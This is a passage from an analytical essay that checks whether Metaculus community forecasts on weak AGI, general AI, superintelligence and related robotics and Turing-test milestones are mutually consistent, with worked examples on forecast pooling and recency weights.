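A moderate positive correlation, perhaps between 0.3 and 0.6, therefore seems more plausible than either extreme. If so, the October 2025 forecasts put superintelligence before general AI, though by less than the 35 months that simple addition suggests. The July 2026 forecasts probably did not, at least at the median. This range is a judgement, since the published quartiles aren't enough to calculate the correlation. To estimate it, forecasters would have to state their gap separately for an early and a late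 AGI.

Even the worst case looks milder when measured in probabilities than in months. With a perfect link, the July 2026 forecasts give superintelligence about a 54% chance by 8 November 2030, and general AI 50%. A small chance that superintelligence resolves first could explain that difference. The gap is harder to explain at earlier dates. By 26 March 2028, superintelligence would have about 36% and general AI 25%, so forecasters would need to give at least an 11% chance to superintelligence coming first. On the same assumption, the October 2025 forecasts give superintelligence about 41% by 13 October 2028, general AI's lower quartile, compared with 25% for general AI.

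### What forecasters may have in mind

All of these calculations measure the gap from weak AGI, as defined by the four-part test. If forecasters had in mind something closer to the general AI question, the July 2026 gap should be added to the general AI median. That puts superintelligence in about March 2033, after general AI, so there is no reversal. A mixture of the two readings would give a date in between.

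Slow progress in robotics could also lead forecasters to date superintelligence before general AI. Longterm Wiki's summary of a February 2025 comparison of AGI questions notes that the systems of the time lagged well behind in robotics, which the general AI question tests with the assembly of a model Ferrari. Metaculus's definition of superintelligence includes cooking and physical sports, so slow progress in robotics should delay superintelligence at least as much as general AI. A forecaster who forgets this when answering the gap question, and thinks of superintelligence as software that outthinks every scientist, could easily expect it before a robot that can assemble the car. That would be a mistake however the two waits are correlated.

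The form of the question may also matter. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median AGI date was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability. If experts are that sensitive to wording, a question about the number of months from AGI to superintelligence could easily elicit a different view of progress than a question about calendar dates. The Metaculus figures don't separate this effect from the others.

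### Does the oracle come before superintelligent AI?

The oracle question offers another check. It counts from weak AGI, as the gap question does, so the two forecasts can be compared without adding medians. If the oracle is easier to build, its forecast should be shorter throughout.

| Snapshot | Oracle, months (quartiles) | Forecasters | Superintelligent AI, months (quartiles) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
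| Sep 2024 | 20.8 | – | 48 | – |
| Nov 2024 | 19.7 (4.5–119) | 231 | 42.2 (12.1–142) | 283 |
| Early 2025 | 19.1 (5.0–98) | 233 | – | – |
| Jul 2025 | – | – | 29.9 (8.2–120) | 320 |
| Late Oct 2025 | 22.4 (5.0–159) | 240 | 32.8 (9.5–135) | 332 |
| Mar 2026 | upper quartile 173 | – | about 34 (upper quartile 124) | – |
| Jul 2026 | – | – | 28.1 (8.5–117) | 357 |

The oracle forecast has the shorter median wherever both medians are known. The gap shrank from 27 months in September 2024 to ten in October 2025, almost entirely because the median for superintelligent AI fell.

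At the late end, however, the two forecasts fell out of the expected order. In November 2024, the oracle's upper quartile was still earlier than the one for superintelligent AI, but the curves had probably already met further out. Metaculus gave a 16.1% chance that the oracle would take more than 360 months. The chance for superintelligent AI was also about 16%, estimated from its upper quartile and the 10.7% chance that it would take more than 600 months. The oracle's upper quartile was 98 months in early 2025. By October it was 24 months later than the upper quartile for superintelligent AI, and by March 2026 it was 49 months later.

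These differences in months correspond to small differences in probability, because the curves are nearly flat at that point. A lognormal curve through the median and upper quartile of the October oracle forecast gives the oracle about a 73% chance of arriving within 135 months, compared with 75% for superintelligent AI, so the 24-month reversal amounts to about two percentage points. In March it was three or four points, if the oracle's median was still near 22 months. The two questions also had different numbers of forecasters, and a few people with very late oracle forecasts could account for a difference this small.

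The reversal is a real but small rule violation if a superintelligent oracle only has to match the best humans, but not if it has to go far beyond them.

A forecaster could also coherently expect the oracle either soon or never. AI companies increasingly build agents that act on a user's behalf, and they may never build a system that only answers questions. A forecaster who accepts only a pure oracle could give it an early median, because answering questions is the easier task, and still assign a large probability to its never arriving. That produces an earlier median with a longer tail, as on Metaculus. The upper quartiles therefore suggest an ambiguity about oracles more than a contradiction about superintelligence.

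## Can a crowd be inconsistent when each forecaster is consistent?

A crowd can be inconsistent even if everyone in it is consistent, because Metaculus pools the forecasts on each question separately. When the same people answer linked questions and carry the same weights, their medians may still not add up, but pooling can't reverse the order of two events if every forecaster agrees on it.

### How Metaculus pools forecasts

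Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these from oldest to newest, starting at 1. If there are N forecasters, forecast number n gets the weight

w(n) = e^√n ÷ (e^√1 + e^√2 + … + e^√N).

Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. According to the current FAQ, about √N people have to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially. The formula fits that description, since the newest √N forecasts carry about 40% of the weight on questions with as many forecasters as the AGI ones.

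Metaculus's community prediction on a yes/no question is the weighted median of the individual probabilities. On a numeric or date question, Metaculus takes the weighted average of everyone's cumulative curves, called a mixture. If one forecaster gives weak AGI a 20% chance by 2028 and another with the same weight gives it 60%, the mixture gives it 40%. The headline date is the median of the mixture. Metaculus excludes bots from both kinds of prediction by default.

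The weights heavily favour recent forecasts. The next table applies the formula to the number of forecasters Metaculus showed for each question in July 2026, except for the oracle question, which uses the October 2025 total of about 240.

| Question | Forecasters | Newest forecasts that hold half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | about 1,800 | 57 |
| General AI | about 1,900 | 59 |
| Gap | 357 | 25 |
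| Oracle | about 240 | 20 |

A headline forecast with 1,800 forecasters therefore depends mostly on the latest hundred or so. The totals may also include people who have since withdrawn their forecasts, in which case even fewer people account for half the weight.

### Why pooling preserves order

Suppose every forecaster believes B cannot happen before A. Let a_i and b_i be forecaster i's probabilities that A and B, respectively, will have happened by a given date. Then b_i ≤ a_i for every forecaster.

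For a mixture, multiply both sides by the forecaster's weight w_i, which is never negative, and add up the results for all forecasters:

Σ w_i b_i ≤ Σ w_i a_i.

The left side is the pooled probability of B, and the right side is the pooled probability of A. The same argument works for every date, so the pooled curves stay in the order that every forecaster accepts.

For a weighted median, let m be the median forecast for A, the lowest probability at which the forecasters at or below it hold at least half the weight. Everyone with a_i ≤ m also has b_i ≤ m, because b_i ≤ a_i. So the forecasters at or below m on B also hold at least half the weight, and the median for B can't be higher than m.

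If two pooled forecasts come out in the wrong order, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false. Different people may have answered the two questions, or the platform may have weighted the same people differently on each. Some people may have updated one forecast but not the other. Or some forecasters may give B a higher chance than A, by mistake or because they read the questions differently. At least one of these must explain why the oracle question had a later upper quartile than the gap question in October 2025.

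The proof also assumes that both questions use the same pooling rule. Suppose three forecasters with equal weights give AGI by 2030 chances of 5%, 10% and 90%. A yes/no question would show the median, 10%, while a date question would show the average, 35%. The same three people can therefore seem to contradict themselves. The difference in pooling rules can't explain a reversal among the four main AGI questions, which all use mixtures, but it matters when comparing a date forecast with a yes/no forecast.

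### Why medians need not add up

Combining forecasts can preserve their order without preserving their sums. In this example, three forecasters are each certain how many years away weak AGI is and how many more years it will take to reach superintelligence, and therefore how far away superintelligence is.

| | Weak AGI | Gap | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Forecaster 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
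| Forecaster 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Mean | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Each forecaster's numbers add up, but the group's two component medians, at two years each, sum to four years until superintelligence, while its median forecast for superintelligence is seven years. A mixture of the three forecasts has the same medians. Metaculus' recency weights would not change these medians either, because no one in a group of three has half the weight.

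The medians fail to add up here because the forecaster who expects AGI soonest also expects the longest gap. If the gaps were reversed, so that the earliest AGI went with the shortest gap, the totals would be 2, 4 and 15 years, and the median total of four years would equal the sum of the other two medians. The published forecasts for weak AGI and the gap would be the same in both cases, so the superintelligence date calculated from them depends heavily on the assumed correlation.

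The means add up, so one remedy would be to publish them instead of medians, but this works badly for AGI dates. One reply to *Metaculus and medians*, a blog post that argues for showing means on some questions, gave the weak AGI question as an example where a mean would be silly. The post's author agreed that the median matters more for arrival dates.

If the same people answered all three questions with the same weights, the three pooled curves would be coherent, even if their medians didn't add up. Each forecaster in the table has a single probability distribution over possible futures, and in each of those futures the date of superintelligence equals the date of weak AGI plus the gap. The weighted average of these distributions is also a single distribution over such futures, so the equation still holds in all of them.

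The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981, in *Marginalization and Linear Opinion Pools*, that weighted averages are essentially the only pooling rule with this property. Suppose a rule F calculates the pooled probability of an event from the forecasters' probabilities for that event and nothing else. Let x and y be the lists of their probabilities for two events that can't both happen. Each forecaster's probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their two entries, so coherence requires

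F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y).

If there are at least three possible outcomes, only a weighted average with the same weights for every event can always satisfy this, so a median will sometimes fail. Suppose three laboratories are competing to build AGI, and each of three forecasters gives a different laboratory 80% and the other two 10% each. The median is 10% for every laboratory, or 30% in total, although one is certain to win. Metaculus acknowledges that the community predictions in a group of yes/no questions need not add up to 100%, even when only one outcome can happen.

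A coherent average can still be a poor summary of what a crowd knows. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of differing forecasts is not the forecast that any possible set of information would support, even if every individual forecast is. If two forecasters each give an event 70% for different good reasons, the average is 70%, but someone who knew both reasons would often go higher. Satopää and Ungar correct for this by extremizing the average, which means pushing it further from the value one would expect without any special information.

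### Different people

The crowds on linked questions often differ in size. In 2022, 203 people on Metaculus forecast that year's monkeypox infections and 77 forecast the deaths, according to *Metaculus and medians*. The medians were about 248,000 infections and 541 deaths, which imply that 0.22% of infected people would die. *Metaculus and medians* estimates the means at 1,729,000 and 2,316, which imply 0.13%. At least 126 of the people who forecast infections did not forecast deaths, so neither percentage necessarily matches what any forecaster believed.

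The difference is larger for AGI. At most 357 of the roughly 1,800 people who answered the weak AGI question, or about one in five, also answered the gap question. People who forecast superintelligence may be unusually interested in it and may expect faster progress than the rest.

An invented example shows how much a small group could matter. Suppose everyone who answers the two date questions belongs to a large group with one set of views. Answers to the gap question come from 328 people in that group and from 29 others, who expect much faster progress and answer only that question.

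| Median forecasts | Weak AGI | General AI | Gap | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 2028 | 2032 | 8 years | 2036 |
| Group of 29 | early 2027 | late 2027 | 1 year | 2028 |

Suppose also that each person's gap forecast is a lognormal curve with quartiles at about half and twice its median. With equal weights, the pooled median on the gap question would be about 86 months. But if the 29 were the most recent forecasters, they would hold 56% of the weight, and the pooled median would fall to about 28 months. Adding that to 2028 gives superintelligence in 2030, two years before the published date for general AI, even though everyone in the example expects superintelligence after general AI.

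The resulting forecast looks much like the real one. Its quartiles are about 10 and 87 months. On Metaculus in July 2026, the quartiles were 8.45 and 117 months and the median was 28.1. However, many other crowds would produce similar figures, including one in which everybody is equally unsure.

The oracle question has so few forecasters that an even smaller group could have shifted its forecast. Between early 2025 and late October, the number of forecasters rose from 233 to 240 and the upper quartile rose from 98 months to 159. If nobody else updated, the seven newcomers held about 22% of the weight. If the earlier forecast is approximated as lognormal, they could have caused the whole change by giving, on average, a 46% chance to values above 159 months. They could easily have done so if they thought that a pure oracle might never be built.

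### Different weights

Even if exactly the same people answer two questions, their weights on the two will differ unless they answered both in the same order. Someone who updates their forecast on the general AI question today has the newest forecast there, but their forecast on the weak AGI question may still be among the oldest.

Suppose 90 sceptics and ten optimists answer both questions, and each thinks weak AGI is more likely than general AI to arrive by 2030. The ten newest forecasts out of 100 carry 43% of the weight, while the ten oldest carry less than 0.1%.

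| Probability by 2030 | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each sceptic | 40% | 20% |
| Each optimist | 95% | 90% |
| Pooled, optimists newest on both questions | 64% | 50% |
| Pooled, optimists oldest on weak AGI and newest on general AI | 40% | 50% |

In the last row, general AI is ten percentage points more likely than weak AGI, although all 100 people believe the opposite. The published quartiles of the real questions have shown no such reversal. The example is extreme, because people with an opinion on AGI probably tend to update both forecasts on the same visit.

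Forecasters can also gain weight in the crowd forecast without changing their predictions. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button that resubmits a user's old forecast as a new one. This makes it the most recent forecast on that question, but doesn't renew the user's forecast on a linked question elsewhere on the site. If the questions are in a question group, though, reaffirming renews all of the user's forecasts in the group, which helps keep the weights aligned.

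### Outdated forecasts

A forecaster whose beliefs are consistent at every visit can still leave inconsistent forecasts on the site. Suppose someone expects weak AGI in 2030 and general AI in 2034. A year later they become more optimistic and change general AI to 2029, but forget to update the weak AGI question. Their forecasts now put general AI before weak AGI, an order they never believed.

Recency weights only partly solve this problem, because they depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If nobody has visited a question for two years, its newest forecast still has the largest weight. Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user renews it or changes that setting. On a question that lasts a year, a forecast expires after about five weeks. On the general AI question, which in August 2025 was due to run from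 2020 to the end of 2199, it would expire after almost 18 years. If the question closed in 2079 instead, that would still take nearly six years.

A withdrawal can also move the community prediction without anyone changing their mind. In the FAQ's example, Alex gives 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%. When Bailey withdraws, the community prediction falls from 60% to 50%. If someone withdraws from only one of two linked questions, the questions no longer have the same forecasters.

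On the gap question, the newest 25 forecasts hold half the weight, and 25 more people had answered it in July 2026 than in late October 2025. Unless some of those newcomers withdrew, at least half the weight in July belonged to forecasts less than nine months old. Those forecasts are fairly recent for a question about superintelligence, but the median date for general AI became three years earlier between January and July 2026.

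Outdated gap forecasts may have contributed to the conflict between superintelligence forecasts. Forecasters moved the general AI date closer in early 2025 but had pushed it back by August. The median gap had also shortened by July, but it had recovered only slightly by late October. People may have shortened their gap forecasts during the optimistic period and never lengthened them again. But a change in who was forecasting would explain this equally well. The gap question's total rose by 37 between November 2024 and July 2025, and if those were all new forecasters, they would hold about two-thirds of its weight.

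Another way of pooling might help with outdated forecasts. *Kairosis* (2024) notes that opinion on a question shifts both gradually and suddenly as news arrives. Its example is seven months of Metaculus forecasts from 2017 on whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. The method estimates when the latest shift happened and gives more weight to forecasts made since then. On the gap question, this could reduce the influence of forecasts made before a major change in AI, even if few people had answered since.

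### Telling the causes apart

The published curves can't separate these explanations, because they don't show who made which forecast. To do that, a researcher would need each person's identity, full distribution and time of forecasting on both questions. For a reversed order, the test could go in four steps:

1. Pool only the people who have current forecasts on both questions, and give everyone the same weight. If the reversal disappears, different people or different weights caused it.
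2. Restore the recency weights for the same people. If the reversal comes back, the weights are enough to produce it.
3. If the reversal survived the first step, keep only the people who made both forecasts within, say, a week of each other. If it disappears now, outdated forecasts are the likely cause.
4. If it is still there, the order proof shows that some people gave the two events in the wrong order at almost the same time. Their comments might show whether they made a mistake or read the questions differently.

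Sums are harder to test because none of the four questions is about the date of superintelligence. The data would show whether people who expect weak AGI early also tend to expect a short gap, but not whether an individual forecaster thinks an early AGI would make the gap shorter, which also affects the correlation.

Anyone with an account can do a small part of this work. Metaculus labels the community prediction "recency_weighted" in its data interface, and according to a guide to the interface, users can also download a version that gives every forecaster the same weight. If two events changed order between the versions, the weighting would be the likely cause. Only approved users can select forecasters by their ID, but researchers can ask Metaculus for private data. *Iqisa*, a software library for forecasting datasets, includes code for handling that data.

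In *Analysing Individual Contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction*, nikos (2023) examined what individual forecasters add to that prediction. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* used Metaculus data to test whether a few accomplished forecasters do better on yes/no questions than the whole crowd. That study tested accuracy, but a consistency test could use the same kind of records, matched by person across the linked AGI questions.

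## Do forecasts for the parts of the AGI test fit the forecast for the whole?

The forecasts for the parts are compatible with the forecasts for the whole, because Metaculus forecasters expect nearly every part to be achieved before the complete test is passed. For general AI, the delay between the two probably comes mostly from the requirement that a robot assemble a model Ferrari. For weak AGI, no single part explains the delay. By early 2026, different AI systems had arguably met three of the four conditions, yet forecasters didn't expect one system to meet all four until 2028.

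### The four parts of weak AGI

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the test's four parts as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, its GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and its GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

The Turing test is the most disputed of the three. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes three camps. Some people think language models have passed the test and show signs of intelligence, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and some think they have not passed. Whether a model passes depends greatly on the length of the conversation. A commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test* noted that Alan Turing's prediction involved only five minutes of questioning, and that it had come true about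 25 years late.

The weak AGI question requires a test closer to the Loebner Prize, which no longer exists. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a forum post from May 2023, the contest ran once more after 2018, without judges, and then ended. Someone would now have to organise an equivalent, and a developer would have to let its model pretend to be human. A trader on Manifold's *AGI when* sold their shares because they expected the restrictions on leading models to delay any resolution by years.

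Metaculus has had two separate questions on the Turing test part, and neither gives a useful date. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed by December 2024, with 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%. Because weak AGI requires passing this test, a consistent forecast for weak AGI by the start of 2026 could be no higher than 60%. The weak AGI forecast in December 2024 was well below that, at about 31% (drawing a straight line between the published quartiles).

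The other forecast, from Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), had a median of July 2031, compared with December 2024 for weak AGI. These dates don't necessarily conflict, because the medal question required the Loebner Prize itself to award the medal, while the weak AGI question accepts any test of the same type. A system could therefore pass the weak AGI test even if the defunct prize never awarded the medal. The medal question had only five forecasters, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous.

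AI models are now capable enough to reach the scores required on the Winograd schemas and the SAT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 98% score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and a model at that level should manage ambiguous pronouns and school algebra. Mollick's earlier examples are less convincing. Mollick credits GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge in general, but the condition requires 90% on a robust version, designed to stop a program from guessing by word association. Mollick also credits GPT-4 with about 75% on the SAT, but the condition requires a score at the 75th percentile of students, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Developers seldom publish a full list of their training data, so a model could easily score well enough on the SAT without anyone outside the company being able to confirm that it met the limit on SAT exams.

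Forecasters expected an AI to master Montezuma's Revenge by early 2026, but apparently none had done so by that March. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes, compared with 100 hours in the weak AGI test. In May 2025, its median was 29 January 2026, with quartiles of 3 March 2025 and 6 May 2027. A quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed, so some of the forecasts were probably out of date. By October, the median had slipped to 28 February 2026, according to the list beside Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024). On 10 March 2026, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) still described an Atari game as the remaining item.

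Forecasters had been too optimistic about this game before. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) asked for the best score by February 2023 by a model without built-in knowledge of the game. The median forecast was about 1.08 million points, and the actual best score was 43,791.

More recent systems learn unfamiliar games much faster. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how well a player works out the rules of new environments. It scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that let it keep its earlier reasoning. Montezuma's Revenge also demands well-timed jumps, so these scores don't establish that a current system could pass that part of the AGI test, but they make it plausible that the part remains unmet mainly because no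 one has run the test.

### The four parts of general AI

The general AI question requires AI to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, and GPT-4.5's success in short conversations falls far short of that. In the exchange about Turing's prediction, the second participant accepted that AI had passed Turing's own version of the test but still thought the stricter one on Metaculus was useful.

In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had 175 forecasters and a median of 10 May 2029. A straight line between its quartiles gives about a 55% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. But Metaculus gave 85% on a similar question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), which uses the version of the test in a long-running bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Two Manifold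 markets on that bet stood at 52% and 55% in November 2025, according to a list beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

The two tests have different rules, and forecasters may consider the one in the bet easier. The 85% also came from a different crowd of 525 people. The different pooling rules for yes/no and date questions probably contributed, since a minority who expect to wait decades would lower the probability from a mixture of forecasts but hardly affect the median. Both 55% and 85% are consistent with the forecast for the whole, which gave general AI a much lower chance, about 32%, by the end of 2029.

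MMLU is almost certainly no obstacle. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 88.7%, and the general AI question now requires a 90% average. APPS is less clear, because GPT-4 solved only 22% of it and few of the stronger models that followed have published scores. Given what coding agents can do in late 2026, flaws in the dataset are a more likely obstacle than the programming itself. If more than a tenth of the interview-level problems contain errors that make a correct program fail, no system can reach 90% by writing correct programs.

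The Ferrari task is the hardest part of the test to put a date on, because the closest forecasts are about different robots and jobs. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) had a median of July 2041 for a robot that can change a baby's nappy. Questions listed beside it gave August 2032 for a reliable, general household robot and 30 March 2027 for a machine that can match a kindergartner at building with LEGO. These dates span 14 years, so the estimate for the Ferrari task depends heavily on which forecast is used in its place.

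Building a computer is a closer match to building a model car. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had a median of 13 August 2030 in spring 2026, though from only 19 forecasters. They cited the need to handle several components at once with millimetre precision as a reason for delay. They also cited reasons for an earlier date, including standardised components and the new robot models that Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind released that April. A model car needs the same precision, and its parts are less standard.

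Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox* is about assembling a new LEGO set of at least 5,000 pieces from the manual, which may be the closest match of all. An undated snapshot shows a headline date of 24 June 2034, which looks much later than the forecast for building a computer because it is a mean, and a few very late outcomes push it later. The probabilities were 4% for 2026, 16% for 2027, 25% for 2028 and 12% for 2029, which add up to 57% before 2030 and put the median in 2029. The market had only four traders, so neither the mean nor the median deserves much weight.

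### A comparison from October 2025

The next table compares the general AI forecast with three of these forecasts from the same month.

| October 2025 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 13 Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 |
| Long adversarial Turing test | 9 Nov 2026 | 10 May 2029 | Oct 2033 |
| General household robot | 24 Apr 2029 | Aug 2032 | Jun 2038 |
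| LEGO parity with a kindergartner | 28 Apr 2025 | 30 Mar 2027 | 7 Jan 2030 |

If the separate Turing test is no harder than the one in the general AI question, general AI can't be more likely by a given date than a pass on the separate test. That limited general AI to a 50% chance by 10 May 2029, and Metaculus gave it about 28%. By October 2033 the limit was 75%, and general AI was at just over 50%. Both forecasts are well below the limit, so the Turing test can't explain why the general AI median is as late as 2033.

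The household robot forecast is much closer to the forecast for the whole. Its median was only ten months earlier than the median for general AI, and its lower quartile was six months later. These lower quartiles can be consistent because the general AI test requires only one successful assembly of the Ferrari, which a robot could manage in a laboratory years before anyone trusts it in a kitchen. They would contradict each other if the assembly required a household robot, because general AI would then reach 25% probability before one of its parts did.

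Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that the Ferrari is exactly as hard as a general household robot, and ignore MMLU and APPS. In June 2033, the Turing test had about a 73% chance of having been passed, and the robot a 54% chance of existing. The chance of both depends on how they are related:

| Relationship between the two parts | Chance of both by June 2033 |
|---|---|
| Successes overlap as little as possible | 27% |
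| Independent | 39% |
| Successes overlap as much as possible | 54% |

The forecast for general AI was 50%, four percentage points below the maximum. Those four points cover futures in which the robot exists but general AI is delayed by another part of the test or by the requirement that a single system pass every part. Forecasters either thought that the same advances would deliver conversation and robotics together, or considered assembling the model Ferrari easier than housework. The second explanation is more natural and also accounts for the lower quartile. On either reading, robotics determines the general AI date.

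Later changes in the forecasts fit this view. The chance of a general-purpose robot that costs under $20,000 and learns new tasks from video before 2030 rose from 45% in October 2025 (listed beside Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally*, 2024) to 74% by July 2026 (Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). Over the same period, the general AI median moved 31 months earlier, while the weak AGI median, which involves no robotics, moved only six weeks earlier. But the number of people forecasting the robot question also rose from 71 to 112, and the general AI question's shorter range may explain some of its movement, so these changes support the view but don't prove it.

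In June 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for general AI was still February 2033, two and a half years after the spring median for robots building a computer. If building a computer is about as hard as assembling the test's model Ferrari, something other than robotics must explain the gap. By July the general AI median was November 2030, only three months after the spring median for building a computer, which may also have changed since then.

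### Why one system can take longer than every part

The requirement of a single unified system adds a step to the bound:

P(one system passes every part by t) ≤ P(every part has been passed by t) ≤ P(least likely part by t).

The first of these probabilities can be close to zero even when the second is 100%. On Mollick's list, for example, three models from three different years earned the three passes. If a fourth program had mastered Montezuma's Revenge that week, a different program would have passed each part, and weak AGI would still not have arrived.

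Some of the conditions for weak AGI work against each other, so a stronger model may not pass every test its predecessors passed, and the wait for a single system that passes all four may not be short. Training a model on more text improves its conversation but makes it harder to meet the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Companies also train their leading models to identify themselves as AI, so the model best able to learn the Atari game may refuse to pose as a human in a Turing test. A developer could make a special version that avoids both problems, but that version would have to pass all four tests itself, and developers have little commercial reason to build it.

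In October 2025, the median for learning Montezuma's Revenge was 28 February 2026 and the median for weak AGI was 17 October 2027. If Mollick was right that the other three parts were already done, forecasters expected about 20 months between the last part and the whole. That gap is long for AI, but it isn't incoherent. In March 2025, when Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was at 29%, a trader cited both the Atari game and the unified system requirement as reasons to bet against it.

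*On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues instead that the Turing test is the hardest of the four parts because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge can look for whatever the machine does badly, while an Atari game stays the same. This was a good argument about ability in 2023. In late 2026 the Turing test still seems the most likely of the four to delay weak AGI, but more because somebody has to arrange it and supply a model that will pretend to be human than because models lack the ability to pass.

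The unified-system requirement also means that comparing the parts with the whole can reveal a contradiction only when a part is forecast to come later than the whole. Earlier dates for the parts, however early, can't show that the forecast for the whole is too late, because forecasters can always attribute the gap to the extra time needed for one system to do everything.

### Do forecasters answer the title or the criteria?

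All of this assumes that people forecast the written test. Someone who reads only "general AI system" might instead forecast when AI will deserve that name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. A forecaster who agreed with Brockman and answered by the question's title would put general AI in 2026, even though no system had yet assembled the model Ferrari that the written criteria require.

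Comments and votes on Metaculus suggest that many people are thinking of the question's title rather than its detailed criteria. In February 2026, Longterm Wiki's copy of the general AI question displayed eight factors that could change the date, including a war over Taiwan, regulation, a funding collapse, limits on electricity and chips, and AI that can apply its knowledge to unfamiliar situations. None mentioned robots, the Turing test, MMLU or APPS. A war or a funding collapse could also delay robots, but people who were thinking about the model Ferrari that a robot must assemble would probably have mentioned robotics at least once.

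In October 2025, 41 people on Metaculus forecast how many years after the silver Turing test "AGI" would arrive. Their median was 1.33 years and their upper quartile was 2.84 years, meaning a 75% chance of AGI within 2.84 years of the test. Combined with the 60% chance of passing the silver test by the start of 2026, this implies at least a 35% chance of AGI by early November 2028 (60% + 75% − 100%). The general AI forecast gave about 25% for the same date. The 60% forecast dates from before December 2024, which may be enough to explain the conflict, but these forecasters may also have had in mind an easier standard for AGI that doesn't include building a model car.

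Forecasts on the general AI question suggest that people were going more by its criteria than by its title. In October 2025, Metaculus gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 96% chance before 2040, but linear interpolation between the quartiles of the general AI forecast gives only about 65% by then. If people were answering the general AI question by its title, the two figures should be closer. Pooling explains some of the difference, as it does for the Turing tests, but probably not all 31 percentage points. The medians for general AI and the household robot are also close, which suggests that many forecasters took the robot requirement into account.

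The upper quartiles are harder to interpret. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive after June 2045, seven years after the upper quartile for a household robot and nearly 12 after the one for the Turing test. They may have thought nobody would ever run the complete test, or a minority may have been imagining an AI far more capable than the test's four parts require.

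The published forecast probably mixes both readings. A good test is to watch the general AI forecast after the release of a model such as Astra, which is very strong at intellectual work but is not a robotics advance. If the general AI date moved much earlier and the robot forecasts didn't change, that would mean many people are answering the question's title.

People who take the criteria literally disagree about whether they are too easy or too hard. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, with seven traders, in a copy from April 2026. Its creator worries that a rigid model could pass the four tests yet be unable to develop truly new abilities. The market will resolve once the Metaculus question does, and will resolve YES if the creator finds it absurd to call the winning system AGI. As a rough guide, they will consider whether the system has a fundamental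 limitation that stops it from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war, or merely needs more computing power and resources. If unsure, they may poll some AI safety researchers. The 76% is therefore mainly a forecast of the creator's future opinion.

The opposite complaint is that the robotics condition is irrelevant. An AI that could do all purely intellectual work would transform the economy even if it could not handle physical objects, and the general AI question could remain open for years afterwards. Both complaints can be right, because the first system that most people would call AGI could fail the test and a less impressive one with better robotic skills could pass it later.

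## Do forecasts about the world after AGI fit the AGI dates?

Most forecasts of economic growth fit the AGI dates, but Metaculus's forecast for the fastest growth this century is too low to agree with the rest. The platform's forecasts of 1% for human extinction after AGI and 40% for existential risk look even further apart. They are hard to reconcile, but they don't contradict each other because they concern different outcomes over different periods.

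### The "Five years after AGI" questions

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions with no prize money, running from 22 July 2024 to 2 January 2036. Unless a question says otherwise, forecasters should assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. This assumption is not a prediction of safety, as the announcement, *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, puts its author's chance of doom at about 60% but argues that people should also plan for survival.

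The introduction to the series doesn't define AGI, so the calculations below assume the term means a system that would resolve the general AI question. A forecaster who pictured a more powerful system would expect AGI later and bigger changes after it.

The next table sets three of the July 2026 forecasts on Metaculus beside recent values.

| Five years after AGI | Median (quartiles) | Forecasters | Recent value |
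|---|---|---|---|
| World economic growth per year | 7.41% (3.38–11.6) | 35 | 3.3% |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% (17.7–55.6) | 28 | about 60% |
| Humans extinct | 1% | 168 | – |

The 3.3% is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate for 2025, which a trader quoted on Manifold. The employment figure is less exact, and comes from a comment on Manifold's *In 20 years, will the employment:population ratio for prime-age Americans be below 70%?*

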